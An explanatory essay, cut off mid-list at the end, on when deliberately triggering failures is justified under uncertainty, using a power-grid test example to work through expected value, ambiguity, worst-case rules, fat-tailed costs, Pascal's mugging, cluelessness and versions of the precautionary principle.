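# Deliberately Triggering Failures When the Consequences Are Unknown: Expected Value, Precaution and Testing

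## The question, a worked example and the terms it needs

A deliberate failure test makes a system fail, or pushes it to where it may fail, so that the testers can learn from the result. Aircraft makers bend a wing until it snaps, companies hire people to break into company computers, and AI developers try to make an AI system misbehave before its users do. The testers predict what the test will do from a model, meaning their account of the system. Usually the model is good enough and the damage is confined to the test setup, and in those cases the decision to test needs no theory.

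Deciding whether to trigger a failure is harder when the model itself is in doubt. Testers learn most from tests whose outcomes are very uncertain, but the harm from those tests is also the hardest to estimate. When is it justified to provoke a failure if nobody can list or weigh all the possible consequences?

An electricity grid is a useful first example because operators know a great deal about grids and keep records of how they fail, but they cannot build a spare one.

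### Cutting a line on purpose

Power grids have protective relays, devices that switch off a line when they sense a fault. A relay can have a wrong setting or a broken part for years without anyone noticing. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, calls this kind of defect a "hidden failure". It stays undetected until another event on the grid makes it start a cascade, a series of outages in which each causes the next. According to *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, relays played some part in 75% of the major disturbances that NERC, the North American reliability organisation, reported from 1984 through 1988.

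Now suppose an operator suspects a hidden weakness and can look for it by deliberately cutting a line. In this invented example, the weakness exists with probability 0.2. If it exists and isn't repaired, it will later cost 100. The test costs 5 and always finds the weakness if there is one, and the repair is free.

The standard way to compare the two choices is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

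EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Without the test, the operator has a 0.2 chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected value is −20. With the test, the operator loses 5 whether or not the weakness is there, so the expected value is −5, which is better by 15.

That calculation leaves out the chance that the test itself does damage. Suppose the cut has probability q of starting a cascade worth −10,000. Testing is now worth −5 − 10,000q, which is better than −20 only if q is below 0.0015, or about 1 in 670.

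| Probability q that the test starts a cascade | Expected value of testing | Expected value of not testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −20 | Test |
| 0.0005 | −10 | −20 | Test |
| 0.0015 | −20 | −20 | Equal |
| 0.005 | −55 | −20 | Do not test |
| 0.01 | −105 | −20 | Do not test |

The threshold depends on some easily missed assumptions. If a cascade can start only on a grid that has the weakness, then q is 0.2 times the chance of a cascade given the weakness, and the operator can tolerate a chance of up to 0.0075 on such a grid. More importantly, the sums so far treat the untested grid as safe from large cascades, but a real hidden failure may start one during an ordinary fault next winter. Suppose this would happen with probability s, and that the repair would prevent it. Testing is then better whenever q is below 0.0015 + s. An operator who thinks q and s are about equal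 should test, because the large cascade is equally likely either way and testing keeps its original advantage of 15. However, s is no easier to estimate than q.

### Where q could come from

The operator needs to know q to within about a thousandth, and records of past outages are one source of evidence. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, grouped 10,942 line outages that one North American utility recorded over 14 years into 6,687 cascades, most of which stopped after a single step. According to the best-fitting curve, about 0.5% of cascades run to ten or more steps. During storms, the figure is 3.7%.

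The half-percent figure gives only a rough idea of how often outages spread. It is more than three times the threshold, so if it were q, the operator should leave the line alone, but it differs from q in two ways. Dobson's outages were faults, which happen at bad moments, whereas the operator chooses the line and the hour. Ten steps of outages also need not cause a loss anywhere near 10,000.

Past tests are closer to what the operator wants. Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) describes disturbance tests on the live grid of western North America as continuing a yearly series that ran from 1999 to 2024. If an operator had completed 26 such rounds without a cascade, and each round carried the same independent chance of one, the operator could exclude, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 11% per round. Lowering that bound to 0.0015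 (0.15%) would take about 2,000 rounds without a cascade.

That leaves the computer model, which has a discouraging history. In August 1996 a large part of the western grid went down. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) compares the planners' simulation with the recording of the real event. The power swings died away in the simulation but continued on the real grid, and the blackout that followed affected more than seven million people across several states. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) replayed the sequence of events with the standard data for the western grid, and their results disagreed with the recordings. They had to add to the model and change its data before the simulation came close to matching them.

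An operator who takes q from such a model is also reasoning in a circle. The test is worth running because the model may be missing something, and that same gap would make q come out small.

Even the 10,000 figure is uncertain. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage records from five US utilities, each with thousands of events. Above a certain size, the probability that a blackout costs more than c was roughly proportional to c^−α. When α is 1 or less, the mean of such a distribution is infinite. The estimated α was between 0.73 and 1.00 for four of the utilities and 1.47 for the fifth.

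No blackout costs an infinite amount, so Ahmad and Dobson also tried capping the cost at that of a total blackout lasting a month. The mean then exists but is still very hard to estimate. For four of the utilities, estimating the mean as precisely as the average logarithm of the cost would take at least a hundred times as many recorded events. They recommend using the logarithm instead, which is sensible for tracking resilience, but an expected value needs the mean. In the grid example, the threshold is 15 divided by the cost of the cascade, so if the true cost is 100,000, the largest tolerable q drops to 0.00015.

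### Three kinds of ignorance

These problems are of different kinds. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) divides the economic literature into risk, ambiguity and unawareness, and these categories suit failure tests well.

Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A utility that has logged thousands of line faults knows roughly how often a line will trip next year, so it can use expected value to compare its options.

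Under ambiguity, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. An operator is in this position when they know that the cut may start a cascade but have no reliable estimate of q. The threshold still helps, because the operator can consider whether q might plausibly exceed 0.0015 without giving q an exact value. If every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, the choice is clear.

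Under unawareness, the list of outcomes is incomplete. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) defines a person as unaware of an event when no combination of the states on that person's own list describes it. The table then has no row for the event, so there is no q to bound. Dominitz and Manski (2026) write in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that classical decision theory treats every state on the list as possible and everything off it as impossible, unless one adds a residual state to cover whatever nobody has listed.

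For an example of an unlisted outcome, Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, points to the halogenated hydrocarbons, industrial chemicals that seemed inert and harmless and turned out to be interfering with the ozone layer. At first the damage did not appear among the formally recognised risks at all; only a few dissenters warned of it. (Stirling's vocabulary differs from the economists'. For Stirling, "uncertainty" means unknown probabilities, "ambiguity" means experts disagreeing about how to frame the options and the harms, and "ignorance" means not knowing what one does not know.)

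Deep uncertainty is a broader term that covers most of these cases. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The term therefore includes a cascade with no agreed q, a failure that nobody has thought of, and a disagreement over how to value a night without power.

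Real cases do not always fit under one heading. On 4 November 2006 E.ON Netz, a grid operator in northern Germany, switched off a high-voltage line so that a ship could pass. The event closely resembles the grid example, although it was not a test. *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2006), by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, gives the sequence almost minute by minute. E.ON Netz staff assumed, without calculating, that the grid would survive the loss of one more element. Switching off the line increased the load on another line, which connected E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE. The relay at E.ON Netz's end would trip at 3,000 amperes and the relay at RWE's end at 2,100. According to E.ON Netz, its dispatchers did not know the lower figure.

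At 22:10 they made a hurried switching move that they expected to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amperes. Later simulations showed that it added 67 amperes. The line tripped, and about 15 seconds later the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the final investigation found that nobody could have stopped the split once lines began to trip.

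Whether this outcome was unlisted depends on whose list is used. RWE stated that it had sent E.ON Netz its relay settings, most recently in 2003, so somebody had the information, but the people on shift did not use it. The list that matters for the decision is the one available to the people making it.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is closer to true unawareness. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the current association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind in Europe. Voltage rose, generators disconnected because of it, and their loss pushed the voltage up further. The automatic defences cut off customers as planned but could not stop this type of failure. The Spanish operator had done its usual calculations for the day, but according to Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025),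 these always assumed that every generator obeyed the rules on voltage control. Some generators did not obey them. High voltage was a known danger, since the generators had protection against it, but the defences were not set up to handle this chain of events.

### What the operator tests, and what keeps the damage in

An operator worried about q can change the test instead of estimating q. The simplest change is to test a copy, such as a simulation or a replica, where a failure hurts nobody. But a copy contains only what its builders knew to include, which was not enough in 1996.

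Testing an isolated part of the real system avoids some of this difficulty. Technicians can take a suspect relay out of service and test it on a bench, where it cannot cause a blackout. But in the common pattern that *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* describes, a relay's defect shows only under conditions that other disturbances create, such as overloads or reversed power flows, so the relay may pass a bench test and still malfunction during a disturbance.

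Only the live grid includes every component, and there is no duplicate to test on. The western North American tests use the live grid. They include switching in the Chief Joseph braking resistor, which suddenly draws 1,400 megawatts. Testers can often use a smaller disturbance, though. PNNL (2009), a US national laboratory, reported that signals of plus or minus 20 megawatts, sent through a direct-current link, gave clear information about how the whole western grid swings, with negligible interference to its operation. The small signal is an effective alternative to the large shock for studying those swings. It would probably not trigger a badly set relay, so the operator in the example may still have to cut the line.

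Containment means the physical, technical or procedural limits meant to keep a test's effects inside the test. Grid operators' N-1 criterion expresses this idea. It requires that the loss of any single element not start a cascade, and that any loss of power to customers be "predictable and locally limited", in the words of the handbook that UCTE quotes. The investigators' preliminary calculations confirmed that the grid did not meet the criterion that evening in 2006.

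According to Red Eléctrica, the accumulated events in the 2025 blackout went far beyond what N-1 covers. The limits inside Spain failed, but the blackout stopped close to the Spanish border when the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. A small area of southern France lost power very briefly, and ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of the European system. Anyone who relies on containment for a test therefore needs to know which failures it would stop.

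### Losses that nobody can make good

The number 10,000 also doesn't show whether the harm can be undone. After the 2006 disturbance, operators had the European grid back to normal in under two hours, and people can recover or replace most of what they lose in such an evening. But if a patient dies because a ventilator stops, that is irreversible harm, a loss that no later action can make good.

Expected value does not account separately for reversibility. It treats one loss of 10,000 the same as a hundred losses of 100, although an operator can learn from the first few small losses and change course, and may have no such chance after the large one. Stirling suggests asking how reversible the effects of any path would be if people later learned that it was a mistake. For a failure test, reversibility is often easier to judge than the value of q.

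Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from worry about irreversible harm. The term covers any rule that allows or requires protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. It is not obvious what the grid operator should do under such a rule. Running the test might start a cascade, but so might leaving the weakness in place, and both cascades are serious, unproven harms.

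## Expected value when the possible outcomes are not all known

To calculate expected value, the grid operator needed a list of states, a probability for each state, and a value for the outcome of each action in each state. A state describes whatever affects the outcome but is outside the operator's control, such as "the weakness exists". Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave expected value its standard modern foundation, called a problem laid out this way a "small world".

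Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first. Two states and three actions make six outcomes, and the cook can weigh them all. The saucer is a small failure test with good containment, since a rotten egg would only dirty the saucer. But the test works because this is a small world, in which every relevant state is known. If the egg looks and smells fine but carries salmonella, it is in a state the cook hasn't considered, and breaking it into a saucer won't reveal the problem.

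### Choices that fit no single probability

Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short set of axioms acts as if they had a definite probability for every state. On this view, an operator who claims not to know q still has a value for q, which others can work out from the bets the operator would accept.

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment in which sensible people do not behave like this. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person can choose between bets that each pay $100:

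| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. The first preference implies that they think red is more probable than black. The second implies the opposite, because C and D are the same bets as A and B with yellow added to each, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg asked people about these bets informally, and later experiments with real payments have often found the same pattern.

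People who choose A and D can explain that they know the odds of those bets, though defenders of Savage call the choices a mistake. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that allows for this preference for known odds. The person keeps a set of probabilities instead of one, works out each action's expected value under every member of the set, and picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest. In the urn, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for A and 0 for B, and 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so the rule picks A over B and D over C, as people commonly do.

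For the grid, suppose the operator knows only that q, the chance that the test starts a cascade, lies between 0 and 0.005. The lowest expected value of testing is −55, compared with −20 for not testing, so the operator should not test. If the grid also has a chance s, in the same range, of a cascade without the test, the lowest expected value of not testing drops to −70 and the operator should test.

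The weakness of this rule is that its recommendation depends entirely on the limit of the range. In the version without s, raising the upper limit for q from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the recommendation from testing to not testing, and few engineers could justify choosing one limit over the other. A wider set of probabilities does not help with unlisted outcomes either because, as Dominitz and Manski point out, all the probabilities in the set cover the same list of states.

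### Choosing by the worst case

An operator who cannot defend even a range for q can use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. Under maximin, the operator chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret instead uses each action's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given state than the best action for that state. The operator chooses the action whose greatest regret across all states is smallest.

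| State | Test | Do not test | Regret from testing | Regret from not testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Weakness, but no cascade either way | −5 | −100 | 0 | 95 |
| Weakness, and the test would start a cascade | −10,005 | −100 | 9,905 | 0 |
| Weakness, and a later fault would start a cascade unless someone repairs it | −5 | −10,100 | 0 | 10,095 |

If the operator lists only the top two states, both rules favour testing. The worst result of testing is −5 and the worst result of not testing is −100. Adding the third state makes both rules favour not testing, because the worst result of testing is now −10,005. Adding the fourth makes both favour testing again, by a small margin. Under maximin, the worst results are then −10,005 for testing and −10,100 for not testing.

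The grid is the same in all three cases, and the operator has only made the list longer. Neither rule depends on how likely the added states are, so a cascade that happens once in a million tests counts as much as one that happens in half of them.

Maximin and minimax regret disagree when a disaster would happen whatever the operator did. If we add to the top two states a storm that wrecks even a sound grid, at a cost of 10,005 with the test and 10,000 without it, maximin now favours not testing. This saves 5 in the storm, but the operator may lose 95 by leaving the weakness in place. Minimax regret still favours testing, because the storm adds a regret of only 5. That seems the better answer, since testing has no effect on the storm.

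### Giving the unlisted outcome a weight

People can add a state only if they can describe it. Dominitz and Manski try to include the catch-all residual state in the calculation. They give every state a degree of membership, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the state belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one, so an operator can take an unlisted failure more seriously without treating the known weakness as less likely.

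Dominitz and Manski then weight each state's values by its membership number and check whether the familiar rules still give sensible results. For example, states with zero membership should make no difference. If the operator's choice is the best one for some state, raising that state's membership should not change that choice. The weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret pass these checks.

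Weighted maximin can fail to distinguish between actions. If all the values are positive, multiplying an impossible state's value by zero makes that state the worst one for every action, so all the actions tie. This does not happen if the values are negative, so the result can depend on where the operator sets zero on the scale. Dominitz and Manski drop the rule.

By definition nobody knows what each action is worth in the residual state. Economists working on contracts have proposed giving the unforeseen a probability and a distribution of payoffs. Dominitz and Manski ask for less, namely a lower and an upper bound on how much worse one action would do than the other. Let A be testing's advantage over the labelled states, m the membership of the residual state, and L and U the bounds on the extra loss from testing there. Under the weighted version of expected value:

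- testing is better if A is at least m × U;
- not testing is better if A is at most m × L;
- otherwise there is no ranking.

In the grid example A is 15. Suppose that in the residual state testing would be worse by between 100 and 10,000.

| Membership of the residual state | Weighted extra loss from testing | Compared with 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 to 10 | Test |
| 0.01 | 1 to 100 | No ranking |
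| 0.2 | 20 to 2,000 | Do not test |

The switches come at membership values of 0.0015 and 0.15. An operator who is sure that the membership is below 0.0015 or above 0.15 can decide without knowing its exact value. Between those values, the calculation gives no answer. The upper value is a hundred times the lower one because U is a hundred times L.

Weighted minimax regret always gives a definite answer, but it ignores the lower bound of 100, so the operator decides on the most pessimistic figure alone. With weights of 0.2 for the weakness and 0.8 for its absence, the greatest regret from not testing is 0.2 × 95 = 19. Testing therefore stays better until m × 10,000 exceeds 19, which means until the membership m exceeds 0.0019.

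These results depend heavily on how the operator sets the weights. The labelled advantage is 15 only because the weights 0.2 and 0.8 come from the earlier probabilities. Since memberships need not add up to one, the operator could give both labelled states full membership because both are plainly possible. The labelled advantage would then be 95 − 5 = 90, the switches would move to 0.009 and 0.9, and a membership of 0.2 would not be enough to decide whether to test.

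A larger assumption is that surprises count against testing. Dominitz and Manski take it from a case for precaution in which one option is well understood and the other is open to unpleasant surprises. But the consequences of leaving a suspect relay in a live grid are not well understood. If the unlisted difference could range from 10,000 against testing to 10,000 in its favour, the weighted version of expected value would rank testing higher up to a membership of 0.0015 and give no ranking above that, so it would never rank testing lower.

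Choosing m is also hard. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to give the residual state a number, and they plan to study how real decision-makers would do it. Data can't update the weight of a state without a description the way they can for a labelled state, because nobody can work out how probable the data would be if the undescribed state were true.

Cogley and Sargent modelled how the US Federal Reserve learned about inflation from 1960 onwards. They had to give the Fed starting beliefs about two theories that nobody had yet developed, and they used a probability of 0.01 for each. In 1959 both theories belonged in the residual state, which covers possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and nobody at the time could have assigned a probability to either.

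### When the worst outcomes have no ceiling

The grid calculation could use bounds because the extra loss was capped at 10,000. Without a cap, the expected value may not exist, a problem that already came up with Ahmad and Dobson's blackout records. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that the problem can also arise with an ordinary bell curve if people have to learn the curve's width from experience.

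Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. An extra unit is worth more to people who consume less. A standard formula for this value, called marginal utility, is C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth.

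If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width is known, very low consumption is so improbable that expected marginal utility is finite. But if people have only n observations from which to estimate the width, they must average over all the widths consistent with the observations, including very large ones. This average is Student's t-distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far fatter tails. At a distance x below the centre, its density shrinks roughly like x^−(n+k), where k represents the strength of prior knowledge. Marginal utility grows like e^(ηx), which is eventually faster than the density shrinks, so expected marginal utility is infinite however large n is.

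Weitzman keeps the sum finite by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The "dismal theorem" is that the sacrifice people should make today grows without limit as this valuation does. With η at 2, a valuation of about 100 times annual consumption per person puts the floor near 0.01, and a valuation of 1,000 times puts it near 0.001. A tenfold change in a figure that nobody knows well therefore changes the weight on the worst case about a hundredfold. Weitzman argues that other ways of removing the infinity have the same defect, because they also make the answer depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

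Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The utility formula has to make zero consumption infinitely bad, which would commit society to spending $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000. The tail also has to be fat enough to make the expectation infinite. In Nordhaus's data on changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1% of the observations, but the tail was still too thin unless people were more averse to risk than researchers normally find.

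This evidence is reassuring about national disasters but less so about a global one, because the countries in the data could trade with others and receive aid from them, and economic records can't include a collapse that nobody survived to record. Nordhaus also argued from ice-core data that the climate's sensitivity has an upper limit. Weitzman had already considered such a limit in his paper and argued that it would leave the damage at high temperatures almost as uncertain as before.

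Nordhaus's most useful point for failure tests is that the theorem does not compare policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes do not affect which policy to choose, even if they dominate the expected value. Likewise, a tester should count only the catastrophes that the test would make more or less likely.

Weitzman allows an exception when we have strong prior knowledge of a limit on total damage, as when the uncertainty affects only a small part of what a society has. Good containment provides that knowledge. A wing that breaks on a test rig can destroy the rig and perhaps the building, so engineers can defend an upper limit on the damage in the calculation. There is no general answer for tests without such a limit. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis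 should apply.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Very large stakes cause problems for expected value even when every number is finite. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However little Pascal believes the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

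Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem extends beyond expected value to other decision rules. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth taking. The person dies that night after 50,000 swaps, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had a probability below one in 10^21 of working.

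All three possible responses are unattractive. One can accept every swap in the series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. One can refuse some swap however large the prize, which they call timidity. Or one can deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better than the starting point. Maximizing expected value leads to recklessness if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and to timidity if there is a limit.

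The same choice arises for harms, which matter more to a tester. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes the reckless view, on which a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse than any given bad outcome. A tester who accepts this should accept any certain loss to avoid even the smallest chance of a sufficiently terrible accident. But leaving the failure undiscovered also has some tiny chance of ending terribly, so the reckless view does not reliably favour caution. The decision depends on which far-fetched disaster has the larger product of probability and harm.

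A cap on how bad an outcome can be would prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that harms have one, since another year of suffering does not seem to matter less because many came before it. If total value is capped, the value of an extra benefit also depends on how near the total already is to the cap. Whether to run a risk today could then depend on how happy people were in some ancient civilisation, which no decision can now affect. Beckstead and Thomas, and the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, use this odd consequence to argue for the reckless side.

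Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This works better for a single test than for a programme of tests. If the threshold is one in a million and each test has a one in two million chance of catastrophe, the rule ignores the risk of every test, but a million such tests have a nearly 40% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep ordinary decision theory and offer a "many muggers" reply. They model it on the objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods, some of whom would punish the belief that others reward. If there could just as well be a mugger who rewards people for keeping their wallets, the first mugger's promise gives Pascal no reason to pay.

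This is a good reply to a story with nothing behind it. It is weaker where some evidence favours one story over its opposite, because a slight imbalance multiplied by vast stakes is still vast. The grid operator is mostly safe from the problem, since the cost of a cascade is limited and a chance of one in a trillion multiplied by any plausible blackout comes to almost nothing. (A stated chance of one in a trillion may itself be wrong, which is a separate difficulty.)

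### Effects that nobody can trace

The discussion so far has treated surprises as rare, but over the long term they are certain. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, in 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts also change who meets whom and which children are born, so their largest effects may come centuries later and be impossible to predict. Lenman concluded that people cannot judge right and wrong by total consequences, because they have almost no idea what these are. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

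The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no reason to think one more likely than the other. The expected difference between the unknown effects of the two acts is then zero, so he can decide based on the foreseeable effects.

Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* argues that the unknown effects of acting and not acting cancel out in expected value in some cases but not in others. They cancel out when each possible bad effect of acting is matched by a similar possible effect of not acting, and there is no more reason to expect one than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, people have real reasons to expect important effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, giving money to prevent child deaths may change population growth,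 and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them.

Both kinds appear in the grid example. Cutting the line at ten o'clock instead of five past may delay a train and change who is born a year later. This gives the operator no reason to prefer either time, so the operator can leave it out. But a successful test might also persuade other operators to copy it on weaker grids, or to repair their relays. Each effect has a plausible mechanism, and the two are not symmetric, so the operator cannot assume they cancel out merely because their sizes are unknown.

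If unlisted effects cancel, the expected difference between testing and not testing in the residual state is exactly zero, and the choice depends only on the advantage of 15 from the listed outcomes. If the operator knows only that the difference is between −10,000 and 10,000, then at a membership of 0.01 the residual state contributes between −100 and 100, so an advantage of 15 is not enough to settle the choice.

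If testing and not testing are truly tied, a small extra advantage for testing, such as 1 unit, should settle the choice. If the operator would still be undecided, they never knew that the two sides were equal, and they have no grounds for counting the unforeseeable effects as zero. The operator can still choose to act on foreseeable effects alone, as people do every day, but that policy needs its own defence.

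### An experiment on the whole universe

All these problems arise in the argument about whether people live in a computer simulation. In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is probably true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to run them, or we are probably in such a simulation. Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly equally among the three, which gives the last a probability of about one in three. The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage later proposed testing for a simulation by studying the pattern of high-energy cosmic rays, which might show traces of it if it divides space into a grid.

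Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that such experiments may have negative expected value. One likely reason to simulate one's ancestors is to study how history might have gone, for example to learn what caused the First World War. This research requires the simulated people to behave much as unsimulated people would. If finding proof that their world is simulated changes their history, the data are spoiled, and the simulators may switch the simulation off.

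Greene compares the experiment to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing a round of Russian roulette. A null result is worth little because a good enough simulation would hide its traces, so no observation could show that the world is unsimulated. A positive result would be a great discovery, but it might also end the world. Greene adds the premise that running an experiment is irrational unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us, which resembles the ruin arguments for precaution. Greene thinks research at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would have needed extreme rewards to justify even a 0.001% chance of disaster.

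As an illustration, Bostrom's one in three can be multiplied by two invented figures: a one in 1,000 chance that the experiment detects a simulation if there is one, and a one in 100 chance that detection leads to a shutdown. The product is about 0.0003%, roughly a third of the figure that worried Greene. But either invented figure could be wrong by a factor of a million.

Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies that every civilisation, including the simulators' own, probably goes through a stage of wondering about simulations, so the simulators would expect it and could not react with alarm each time. This is persuasive about philosophy, and Greene agrees that people in an unsimulated world would theorise too. It also covers experiments that find nothing, since scientists in an unsimulated world would run those as well. But the danger in Greene's argument comes only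 from a genuine detection, which could not happen in an unsimulated world.

Even if an experiment correctly detected that we live in a simulation, little might change. People would still need to prevent wars and pay rent, and many already believe that somebody created the world. A faulty experiment could also lead an unsimulated civilisation to believe it was simulated, so simulators studying their own history might want to see how such a belief affects people.

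The most damaging reply is that the simulators might prefer worlds that discover they are simulated. The simulators may suspect that they are simulated themselves and want to see how a society reacts to the discovery. They might then shut down worlds that never test for it. Greene allows for simulations built to study such a discovery but treats them as an exception. Once we include this possibility, a worst-case rule gives no reason to avoid the experiment, just as adding the fourth state to the grid table removed the case against cutting the line.

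Greene denies that the argument is another Pascal's Wager, because it uses finite values and a specific hypothesis that has some evidence behind it. The distinction is fair, but the opposite hypothesis remains even with finite stakes. Someone who wants to forbid the experiment has to show that a shutdown after a discovery is more likely than a shutdown for failing to make one. Greene's evidence, an extrapolation from how people use simulations in research today, may slightly favor the first. But because the whole world is at stake on both sides, the decision then depends on a guess about the motives of beings nobody has observed.

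## Precautionary principles and the objections to them

Precautionary principles let people act before anyone has proved a harm, and much of the demand for them comes from past mistakes. Regulators disregarded the dangers of asbestos while nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time they had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to Tanja Rechnitzer's survey *Precautionary Principles* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

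Most versions of the precautionary principle have the same structure: if an activity threatens a certain kind of harm, and the evidence reaches a certain level, then somebody should take a certain kind of action. The versions differ greatly in which harms, what level of evidence and which actions they specify.

### Three official versions

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". States can still delay for other reasons without violating it.

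In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. Their statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring that the harm be serious or the measures cheap.

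The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats the principle largely as a procedure. Officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the size of the risk uncertain, they choose a response, which may be a ban, a warning, a research project or no action. The response must be proportionate and must not aim at zero risk. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review their decision as new evidence comes in.

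| Version | Harm that triggers it | Evidence required | Action called for | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective prevention | Not mentioned |
| SEHN, Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Precautionary measures, after looking at all alternatives | On whoever proposes the activity |
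| European Commission | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything proportionate, including research or no action | Decided case by case |

### Who has to prove what

Normally, opponents of an activity have to show, to some standard, that it is harmful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes shifting this burden so that proponents have to show, to some standard, that the activity is safe. They don't have to prove that it is absolutely safe, which would be impossible. Shifting the burden also gives a company a reason to collect data about its product, which it may prefer not to investigate if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

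Requiring evidence of safety before a deliberate failure test risks circularity, because that evidence may have to come from the test. The European Commission describes an exception in European law that avoids this problem. The law already puts the burden of proof on producers of drugs, pesticides and food additives, and officials may not authorise a substance while its risk to health remains too uncertain, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". The Wingspread statement contains no such exception.

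It can also be unclear who the proponent is. An operator who wants to cut a line is proposing an activity, but running a grid with a suspect relay is an activity too. If only people who propose changes bear the burden of proof, nobody has to justify leaving an existing danger in place.

### Limits on the worst-case rule

Philosophers have tried to turn these texts into rules precise enough to decide a case. Maximin is an obvious candidate, but on its own it is far too cautious. Suppose one action gives 7 in one state and 6 in another, while a second action gives 15 and 5 in the same states. Maximin picks the first action because its worst outcome is better, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

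In 2006 Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under conditions that he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, they are:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
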